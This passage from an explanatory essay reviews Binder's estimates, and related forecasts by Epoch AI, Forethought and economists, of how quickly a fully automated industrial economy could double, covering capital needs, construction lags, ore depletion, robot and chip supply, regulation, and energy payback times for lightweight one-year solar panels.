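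Other wealthy countries give broadly similar results. Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with coarser data for 18 wealthy countries, leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their data were distorted. The growth rates ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. The United States was exactly at the average. Binder could not find reliable data for China, but he expects somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labor and less capital.

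The estimate is less precise than "398 sectors" suggests, because the BEA reports capital for only about 70 broad industries. Binder therefore had to assign each sector the capital needs of its broader industry. Since capital determines the growth rate, this averaging could hide an unusually capital-intensive step in a supply chain.

The other problem is that the BEA might value a ten-year-old press at half its original price even if it still stamps as many parts as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has to build nearly all its presses new, at full price. If new capital cost one and a half times as much as the BEA's figures show for the same capacity, the rate of 0.79 would fall to a little over 0.5. The right correction is hard to estimate because some used equipment does produce less, while some loses value only because better models come out. It probably lengthens the doubling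 time by months rather than years.

### Construction lags

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. This delay costs little at today's interest rates, but in an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished building for two years are idle for more than two doublings. The effective lag is about half the construction time, because builders bring in the last materials just before they finish. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so its effective lag was less than three months.

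In a later part of the series, Binder gives a simple formula for an economy with one kind of capital. If capital could grow at rate a without any lag, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × lag).

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because more is lost by waiting when growth is fast, which in turn slows the growth. Trial and error gives the following doubling times for a lag of six months.

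| Growth rate without lag | Doubling time without lag | Doubling time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 per year | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| 4 per year | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |

Making the machines four times as productive cuts the doubling time by three-quarters if there is no lag, but by less than three-fifths if there is one. Lags therefore matter little to a claim that industry could double every two years, but they matter a great deal if the claim is that it could double every month.

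For the full set of sectors in *Part 1*, a lag of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. A two-year lag for buildings would lower it to 0.48, which still gives a doubling time of less than a year and a half.

Industry can double in less time than a single mine or plant takes to build, if builders start early enough. If a mine takes three years to build and industry doubles every year, builders must start enough mines now to supply an industry eight times as large as today's. This is feasible if mines are a small part of total capital, as they are now.

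### Ores, oil and the switch to electricity

Fast growth would also use up the best deposits. *The limits to explosive growth*, an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, includes the objection that producing thirty times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. Binder checked this one resource at a time in *Part 1* and found that it is right about oil and mostly wrong about metals.

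Iron supply is not a problem. The poorest iron ores in use contain about half as much iron as the richest, so mining ten times as much would require at most 1.4 times as much equipment per ton. Aluminium is also abundant, making up 8% of Earth's crust. Copper is scarcer. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Each time the grade halves, miners have to dig and crush twice as much rock per ton of metal.

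Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy ten times as large would need about ten times as much copper in total. By then the ore would contain only 0.15% copper, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton as now. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Industry could switch to aluminium for most wiring and for motors, though aluminium motors are about 30% larger.

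Because mining accounts for little of total capital, Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only 0.02 per year over the first several doublings. But his estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is 3.3 doublings away. After 8.3 doublings, industry would use all the power that solar panels on land could supply, and it would need about 300 times as much metal as today. Present methods of mining copper would have failed long before then.

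Oil would run short much sooner. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Building a second copy of the world's capital would take an estimated 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil burned while it is being built. Building an economy five times as large as today's would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight or ten times its present size, and coal would last even longer, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

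Industry would therefore have to switch to electricity fairly early. With plants staffed around the clock and at projected 2030 costs, Binder estimates a doubling time of 1.4 years if all the power is nuclear (a growth rate of 0.50 per year) and 1.5 years if it all comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage (0.45 per year), compared with 0.88 years for fossil fuels at today's cost. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little for reliable power, so the solar figure is optimistic for a grid that must run all night. At today's costs, Binder says the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

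His combined estimate is milder. He doubles the capital needed for mining and fuel, as a rough allowance for both poorer ores and the new power supply, then adds the lags.

| Costs included so far | Growth rate, staffed around the clock | Growth rate, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.20 |
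| Construction lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The growth rates in the last row correspond to doubling times of 1.2 years and 9 months if the economy reinvests all its output, and longer if people consume some of it. A fully electric economy staffed around the clock would grow more slowly than 0.59 per year, since its rate is 0.45 or 0.50 before accounting for any lags.

### Production methods chosen for cheap labor

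All these figures assume that robots replace workers and change nothing else. Companies chose today's methods because workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. In a fast-growing automated economy, labor would be cheap and capital expensive, so different methods would be more profitable. Later in his series, Binder estimated how much faster the economy could grow if it used only methods that exist now or once existed.

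He is most confident about removing what only people need. Factories without human workers don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Assuming robots also build as fast as today's best crews, this gives a growth rate of 0.88. He adds three other changes:

- AI could run average plants more like the best ones. In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close a third of the gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data.
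- Industry could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine designed to last thirty years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the total.
- Companies could use more labor and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so many hands with simple tools would often beat a few with elaborate ones.

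Together, the four changes give growth rates of 1.28 to 1.41, or doubling times of about six months. The durability figures are especially uncertain. Binder says that Claude, an AI model, estimated how much cheaper designers could make each type of equipment, and that no measurements support these estimates.

Historical data provide a separate check on whether labor-heavy methods would speed up growth. The US has published input-output tables since 1947. Binder used them to calculate the maximum growth rate in each period if labor were free, and found that it fell by more than half over seventy years. Companies had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital per ton of steel. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a bad investment today, but a good one if robots did the fifty jobs.

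Binder then let his model choose the best method for each product from those used in five different years between 1947 and 2017. He allowed this for only 97 of the 398 sectors, since a 1947 accountant or computer has no useful modern equivalent. When he included only products he could compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and removed what only people need, the growth rate was 1.12. With all 97 sectors and most of the other changes, it was 1.69 to 1.84.

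Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower growth rate is much better supported than the higher one, which assumes several uncertain gains combine. Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods. If these methods still need a solar grid with plenty of storage, the doubling time could easily be closer to a year again.

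### What growth models add

Economists who study full automation usually work with much simpler models, in which the whole economy makes one product. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many of them. If machines can replace workers perfectly, output is

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and B the output per worker. A is the number of machines that one machine can build per year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at rate sA − d. With A = 1, s = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the growth rate is 0.7 and the doubling time is one year.

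In the model, growth is exponential even without new inventions, but its speed depends on A, which has to come from data like Binder's. The model therefore doesn't independently confirm the one-year figure, although *Part 1* lists Trammell and Korinek among several estimates that agree with that figure, along with a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson with observing that automation can happen even if robots don't become cheaper. As long as wages keep rising, any machine that can do all human work will eventually be profitable to build.

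They also follow Hanson in including land and other natural resources whose supply is fixed. In their formula, output depends on machines raised to a power slightly below one, so doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output. They put natural resources' share of income below 5%. At 5%, output per machine falls by 3.4% each time the machines double. After nine doublings it is 27% lower, which would lengthen a one-year doubling time to between 16 and 17 months. The formula probably understates the slowdown at that point, because it assumes people can always make up for scarce land with more machines.

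Other models predict that growth would keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of a longer review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, explains the reasoning. A larger economy produces more inventions, so doubling the workers, machines and research more than doubles output. Until now, the number of workers has grown more slowly than output. Once machines can do the work, all the inputs can grow together, and each doubling is faster than the one before. Forethought's case, in which the growth rate itself keeps doubling, is an example. Epoch AI calls the evidence strong but not conclusive, since unknown bottlenecks may be holding growth to its present rate.

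### Tasks that resist automation

Many economists expect much slower growth. In the best-known low forecast, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1% to US GDP over a decade. Binder replies that such a forecast essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. It therefore isn't an estimate of how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

A more serious objection is that full automation may be very slow to arrive, because the last few tasks would hold back all the others. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". A car factory with excellent robots for 99 of its 100 jobs makes no cars if nobody can do the last one. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with existing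 machines improving at their historical pace. Growth depended on automating more tasks because, they find, slow tasks soon limit the gains from better machines for a fixed set of tasks.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* reports a model in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree so widely mainly because economists take weak links seriously as a limit on growth. He also notes that little in the model is specific to AI.

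Binder's calculation assumes that no weak links remain, so the two results don't contradict each other. In *Part 1*, he says that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that this forecast may be right. A forum member made a similar point when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, writing that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is.

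Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could all do that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that someone would have automated the last tasks by then.

The arithmetic is right if every task takes the same amount of labor and everyone can do the remaining ones. In general,

possible growth = share of workers who can do the remaining tasks ÷ share of labor those tasks need.

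| Share of labor still human | Growth if every worker can help | Doublings | Growth if a quarter can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 | 1.25-fold |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 | 5-fold |
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 | 25-fold |
| 1 in 300 | 300-fold | 8.2 | 75-fold |

If people still had to do one task in twenty, industry could grow about twentyfold before it ran out of workers. That would transform the world economy, but it is only 4.3 doublings, about half the number needed to use as much energy as solar panels on all land could supply. To reach that level, the human share of tasks would have to be below about one in 300. The last tasks to be automated are likely to be ones that few people can do, such as adjusting the machines that make advanced chips. Retraining would help, but it takes years.

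Once every available worker is busy, industry can double only when the labor it needs per unit of output falls by half. Jones and Tonetti estimate that historically about 2% of the tasks not yet automated became automated each year. If the labor needed per unit of output fell at that rate, industry would take about 34 years to double. If AI researchers halved that labor requirement every year, industry could keep doubling annually.

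Industrial growth also has fewer weak links than the whole economy, because steel mills can multiply without services such as haircuts being automated. But it does need mines, construction sites, power grids and chip plants, and a single missing step in any of them could hold it back. Some readers of Binder's posts expected that step to be chip production, because it is extremely complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the capital and that industry could compensate for long delivery times by expanding chip production earlier. He admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad sectors might hide such a bottleneck.

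## How long the changeover from today's economy would take

With present methods, industry could double in about a year only if most of it consisted of mines, metalworks, machine factories, building sites and power plants. Today's economy has too few of these to double that fast, so its first doubling after full automation would take longer than later ones.

### How fast the parts grow now

Some parts of a future automated industry are already doubling quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates how many robots manufacturers built in 2025 and how fast yearly production had grown since 2022.

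| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

If these trends continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that number, because it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in car and electronics factories, takes eight years to double.

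At its 2025 pace, solar output doubles in 2.6 years, but it still supplies only a small part of the world's energy. Data centers are growing faster, judging by what their owners spend. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms put $380 billion into buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expect about twice as much in 2026. In *Part 1*, a server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and draws 12 kilowatts. If the firms had spent all of the 2025 money on data centers, they could have bought about 900,000 servers, which would draw almost 11 gigawatts, or 0.3% of the world's average electricity generation.

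These products can grow fast because they use only a small share of what the rest of the economy produces. At 60 kilograms each, all the humanoid robots of 2025 weighed less than 1,000 tons in total, about as much as the steel a large mill makes in a few hours. People still build the factories, install the panels and wire the data centers. None of these industries makes its own inputs, so their growth rates are weak evidence of how fast an industry could grow if it had to supply itself.

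### Why the first doubling takes longest

Suppose the machine shops in a simple economy make ten more machines a year than they need to replace worn-out ones, and each machine added to a shop raises output by one machine a year. Doubling the number of power plants takes 100 machines, so it would take ten years if the shops sent all their spare machines to the power plants.

Building more shops first is quicker. If the shops keep their spare machines for three years, their yearly output rises from 10 machines to 20, 40 and then 80. They can then equip the power plants in fifteen months, for a total of four and a quarter years. The next doubling of the power plants takes 200 machines, but the shops can make those in two and a half years because they no longer need to expand first.

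Binder modelled this changeover for the whole US economy, using a simplified 71-sector version of the 2017 input-output tables. Each sector starts with the equipment it has now. A computer program then calculates how much each sector should produce and which sectors should get the new equipment for the economy to reach its fastest-growing mix as soon as possible. Consumers keep getting what they get today, and foreign trade stays the same.

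The result hardly depends on what the economy is meant to produce in the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on a long trip should take the highway wherever they are going. Someone who wants as many shoes as possible in fifteen years should spend most of that time building machine factories, metalworks and power plants, and switch to shoes near the end.

In the model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of either. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the sectors that matter for growth because they are already large and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Utility output is a proxy for energy use, so it shows how far the whole economy has grown.

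| Output of utilities | Plants run as now | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times include the cost of robots and computing. Free labor would shorten the times in the left-hand column by only two to six months. With plants run as now, the three doublings take 4.3, 1.9 and 1.5 years, or 7.7 years in total. At the long-run doubling time of 1.3 years in this version of the model, they would take 3.9 years, so the changeover causes a one-time delay of nearly four years. With plants staffed around the clock, the delay is about two years.

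The program assumes perfect planning and no competing owners, so real investors would probably take longer. Binder expects them to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, and he thinks factories might hire more people during the boom. But the economy may already have shifted toward robots and machinery by the time AI can do all the work. A country with more heavy industry would also have a head start. China makes more than half of the world's steel, so its changeover could well be shorter than the American one.

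### Construction lags and old buildings

In the model runs so far, every new plant starts producing immediately. Binder also ran the model with construction lags. The times below are for plants staffed around the clock.

| Average lag | Utilities double | Utilities quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half a year | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| One year | 5.6 years | 7.8 years |

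A lag of half a year delays the first doubling by 1.7 years, more than three times the lag, because the economy has to wait in every round of building. In the toy economy, machines went through three rounds of shop-building before any of them reached a power plant.

Most factories take one to two years to build, so the average lag is six months to a year. Binder expects robot crews to cut that to three to six months. He therefore estimates that electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

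Reusing parts from buildings and equipment that the economy no longer needs would hardly speed up the changeover. The United States has about $50 trillion worth of buildings and equipment, including far more houses, shops and offices than a fast-growing industry would build. When Binder added this option to the program, utilities doubled at most a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large share of the parts could be recovered. People still use most of the buildings, and a house contains little that a power plant needs. Putting off purchases of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods would free up even less, because they make up under 2% of consumption.

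Converting a factory to a similar product works much better. According to Denain and Rivière, Ford needed eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from gasoline cars to electric ones. Car factories could switch to robots about as quickly, but the robots would still need new power plants and mines.

### Starting with a small automated sector

Governments and companies might put only a small part of their money into automated industry at first. Binder's formula for an automated sector with steady outside investment covers this case. Total output has doubled when the sector produces as much as the old economy. If investors give it a share f of GDP every year, and it grows at rate g and needs c dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, this takes

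time = ln(1 + g × c ÷ f) ÷ g,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The following times are for g = 0.6 per year and c = 3, which is roughly the value of all US buildings and equipment divided by GDP.

| Share of GDP invested each year | Time until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years |

Thirteen percent is about what US businesses and households now invest in physical capital, including housing, so it is close to the most that investors could redirect. If they invested only a 130th as much, the wait would be less than three times as long. The sector would start at a 130th of the size, or seven doublings behind, and seven doublings take eight years at this growth rate.

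A value of 3 for c is probably too high, because it includes houses. A sector that reinvests all its output and grows at 0.6 per year can have only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, dollars of capital per dollar of output after subtracting wear. Using 1.7 instead of 3 shortens each time in the table by about a year.

The formula is least reliable when the automated sector is a small share of the economy, because it assumes that even a tiny sector can make everything it needs, in the right proportions, from the first day. An automated sector worth a thousandth of GDP could hardly have its own chip plants, so it would have to keep buying chips from the old economy.

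The $380 billion that the five technology firms spent in 2025 is a little over 1% of US GDP. If they invested the same share of GDP in an automated sector every year, total output would double in a little over eight years, or about seven at twice the share. The eight-year period has not begun, because the firms are spending the money on data centers that people build and maintain.

### Robot factories and gears

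Robots are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing industry needs, but the changeover can't begin without them. In Binder's model, with plants staffed around the clock, the number of robots reaches about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

Denain and Rivière asked whether manufacturers could keep up with this kind of demand. They assumed that human engineers and workers still run the factories, and didn't count any help from robots in building more robots. A new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so a shortage of human workers is unlikely to stop the first wave.

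The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so present production is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if no one else buys any. That is about five doublings above 2025 humanoid output, so manufacturers would reach the limit in two and a half years if output doubled every six months.

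Other component limits would then soon follow. Torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, the screws that move the limbs to 1.5 million, and servo motors to about 4.5 million. More dexterous hands would make the gear shortage worse. Tesla's current design has roughly 50 actuators per hand, and if most manufacturers adopted similar designs, each robot could need three times as many gear reducers.

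All these parts are much easier to make than chips. Reducers need to be accurate to micrometers rather than nanometers, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think production could grow ten- to thirtyfold by 2030 if demand suddenly jumped. They also looked at how fast factories had expanded in wartime. US fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The same acceleration would make the production of arms, drones and wheeled robots double every 10 to 16 months.

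Their forecast assumes that demand will jump at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder's model requires roughly 5 to 10 million a year by then if the jump in demand marks the model's first year.

Even 20 million robots would barely show up in energy statistics. At about a kilowatt each, they would use 20 gigawatts, just over half a percent of the world's electricity.

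Whether the robots would last is harder to judge. A humanoid whose elbow motor wears out in a week would not earn back its cost. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI and its machines could maintain themselves and multiply without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere, and suspects that repairs and thin profits are part of the reason.

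Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. Growing from one robot to 100 million in ten years means doubling every four and a half months, and reaching a billion in twenty years means doubling every eight. These doubling times are as short as the optimists'. Lee disagrees with them mainly about how long it will take to develop a good enough robot, which would happen before the changeover starts.

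### Advanced chips

Chips could delay the changeover even if they don't limit growth in the long run. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on LessWrong, puts ASML's capacity at about 65 machines a year and its delivery times at 12 to 18 months. The essay counts these among the limits that would remain if AI did all the engineering and planning but had no humanoid robots to do the physical work.

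Chip plants also rely on know-how that nobody has written down. Thousands of technicians know from experience which settings a particular machine needs. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the plants running again. Cotra replies that chip production is so profitable that companies will train AI on these tasks, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument is convincing if the industry automates while the technicians are still there to copy, but it would be much weaker if they were gone.

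Binder, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, doesn't expect chips to limit long-run growth, and his transition model makes him doubt that they would delay the changeover either. But that model groups chips with computers and other electronics in one sector, so it can't represent a lack of advanced chips when circuit boards are plentiful.

The number of chips needed depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. *Part 1* estimates that one server could do the mental work of about 130 people, so 1.2 million servers could replace all 160 million US workers. They would cost about $520 billion, less than the five technology firms expect to spend in 2026. If this estimate is right, the changeover could start with roughly as many chips as factories already make.

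If a worker's job takes a thousand times as much computing, the same changeover would need 1.2 billion servers, and chip production would have to double ten more times to supply them as quickly. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer affects the length of the changeover more than ASML's delivery times do.

### Regulation

Governments could delay the changeover by refusing permits for mines, power plants or robots. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not stop it, because any state or country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors. He makes a similar argument about companies that are slow to adopt AI, which he thinks would delay the changeover by a few years at most.

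His argument is more about whether the changeover happens somewhere than about how long it takes. How much time permits add depends partly on whether the wait comes before or after construction. If every power plant needs two years of paperwork before construction starts, companies can apply for many plants at once and lose the two years only once. But if finished plants have to stand idle until an inspector approves them, the wait works like a construction lag, and in Binder's model each year of lag delays the first doubling by about three years.

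If a small country allowed self-replicating industry while larger ones refused, it would start with less industry than they have. With a tenth as much as the United States, it would need 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, which would take three to four years at about a year per doubling. It might need longer if other countries wouldn't sell it chips and machine tools.

### Faster forecasts

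Forethought expects physical output to rise quickly even before robots take over, because AI could direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could increase output tenfold within a few years. Binder's results make that hard to believe if production methods stay the same. Even with free labor, utilities in his model take 7.2 years to reach eight times today's output at present operating hours. For output to grow tenfold in a few years, AI would have to get several times as much from existing equipment or find much faster ways to build more.

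The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and a car weighs roughly twenty times as much as a humanoid robot. By weight, car factories and their suppliers already process enough material for well over a billion humanoids a year. In the most optimistic case, superintelligent AI could redirect all of this production to robots within a year, making them plentiful almost at once.

But weight is the wrong measure, because a robot has many small, precise joints, while a car is mostly sheet metal and castings. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, and a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. If floor space is the limit, converting every car factory in the world would produce about 80 million humanoids a year rather than a billion.

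Making a billion humanoids a year would also take 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times the present supply. Starting from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, production would have to double sixteen times, or once every 23 days, to reach that rate in a year. Even in China, a new factory takes at least six months to build. A billion humanoids within a year of superintelligence would therefore require AI to build factories and make gears many times faster than the best crews do now.

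## How short the doubling time could become

The doubling times from economic data assume production methods that exist now or once existed. New technology could shorten them, but only down to a limit set by physics. *Part 4* of Binder's series, posted in June 2026, estimates that limit for energy, which every industry needs to copy itself.

### Energy payback time

A power source cannot copy itself faster than it earns back the energy that built it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, the stock of panels grows by a tenth per day and doubles in 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. In general,

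shortest doubling time = 0.693 × energy payback time.

As in Lackner and Wendt's desert colony, faster robots would not shorten the doubling time. An industry that ran on these panels could grow faster than its supply of panels for a while by using less energy per product, but not indefinitely.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so panels that power their own production can't double in less than about eight months. Binder calculates a longer minimum from the US input-output tables. In a fully automated, solar-powered economy, the power sector would need 1.6 years of its own output to replace itself, which rules out doubling in under 1.1 years. The whole economy would double in 1.4 years, so energy would be by far its tightest constraint.

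Binder then looked for the power system that could most quickly generate the energy needed to build it, assuming known physics and decades of engineering progress. At the physical limit, fossil fuels, nuclear fission and solar power could all do this within days or weeks. He chose solar because fossil fuels run out and release carbon dioxide, nuclear plants are large and slow to build, and wind and hydropower can't grow large enough.

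### The least energy that materials need

Most of the energy needed to build a solar power system goes into making its materials, and thermodynamics sets a minimum for that. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy per kilogram, whatever the process. Chemists call this minimum the Gibbs free energy of synthesis and can calculate it from standard tables. For most materials, it is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram.

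| Material | Energy used now (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Silicon for electronic switches | 66 | 8 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |

The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of effort have barely changed that. Published figures often make the gap look wider because they include the fuel burned to generate electricity. For some materials the gap really is wide, but it is hard to close. Copper miners have to crush about 200 tons of rock per ton of metal, which takes far more energy than the chemistry does. Titanium makers still use an energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

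Even if every process reached its minimum energy use, the energy needed to build Binder's power system would fall by only a factor of three to four. Using less material saves much more, because the thickness of a layer can vary by a factor of thousands, while the energy per kilogram usually varies by a factor of about ten between materials.

### A panel that lasts one year

Most of an ordinary solar panel's weight protects it outdoors for 25 years. In an industry that doubles every few weeks, a panel would have powered the production of many copies of itself long before then. Binder therefore designed every part of his system to last only one year.

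His panel is a plastic film that machines would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It has two light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for near-infrared. Both are made of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick catches about 99% of the light it can use. The whole film is about 85 micrometres thick, roughly the width of a human hair, and weighs 100 grams per square metre with its staples.

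About half the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic, and nearly a third into aluminium oxide coatings that keep water out. The absorbers account for only 7%.

A square metre of panel takes 4.08 MJ to make. At a sunny site it receives an average of 200 watts over day and night. Binder assumes that it converts 25% of this into electricity, then loses a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and internal wiring:

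200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts.

Dividing 4.08 million joules by 40 watts gives 102,000 seconds, so the panel generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours. Higher efficiency could not shorten this time by much, because the laboratory record for this type of cell is 28% and the theoretical limit for any cell with two absorbers is about 46%.

### Wires and batteries

To deliver power, the panels need copper cables to collect the current from each hectare and a converter to raise its voltage for transmission. Building the cables and converter takes about half as much energy as building the panels, so the panels need 1.7 days to generate the energy used to build all three. Binder's converter uses ordinary silicon switches because silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. This makes the converter's iron core about 2.7 times heavier.

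Factories that run at night also need storage. Binder chose iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. Building a device that stores energy in matter usually takes more energy than the device can hold, because the chemical bonds that store the energy also have to be made. Iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain, so iron-air batteries take only 3.8 MJ to build for each MJ of storage. Lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material. But an iron-air battery gives back only 55% of the energy that goes in, so it needs more solar panels to charge it.

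Over long distances, transmission lines take more energy to build than any other part. Binder assumes bare aluminium cables on steel towers at 500,000 volts. A higher voltage would allow thinner cables but require taller towers. Building the cables and towers takes 0.44 MJ per kilowatt of capacity for each kilometre, so a 1,000-kilometre line takes 0.44 MJ per watt, more than four times as much as the panel.

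One watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so for a system with storage that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, the payback time in days is the energy needed per watt delivered, in MJ, divided by 0.0864.

| Component | Energy to build (MJ per watt) | Days to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.900 | 10.4 |

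The panels take 0.154 MJ per watt instead of 0.102 because the field has to be 50% larger to make up for losses in the batteries and the power line.

Distance affects the payback time more than anything else in the design.

| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
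| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

On the longest power lines, batteries save more energy than it takes to make them. Without batteries, a line from a solar field is idle at night and must carry a large current at noon. Losses rise with the square of the current, so the line needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same energy steadily. A fast-growing industry would therefore do best to build its smelters and factories next to its solar fields.

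### Factories and lags

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow doubling in about a week if the factories that make the panels and cables took no energy to build. The energy used to build a factory normally hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of output. But in an industry growing at rate g, the average factory is only 1/g old, or 20 days at 5% growth per day, so that energy is spread over much less output.

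Binder compares plants by their breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before it has used as much energy making products as it took to build the plant. One of his aluminium smelting cells takes 2.6 million MJ to build. It makes 810 tons of metal a year, which takes about 62 million MJ, so its breakeven time is 16 days. If the average cell has run for only 16 days, including the energy used to build the cells doubles the total energy needed per ton of aluminium.

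The cost of building a plant adds to the payback time in proportion to the growth rate:

added payback = payback without the plant × breakeven time × g.

Smelting aluminium accounts for about 3 of the 10.4 days. At 5% growth per day, the smelting cells add 3 × 16 × 0.05, or 2.4 days. Adding up all 36 processes in the supply chain gives

payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g,

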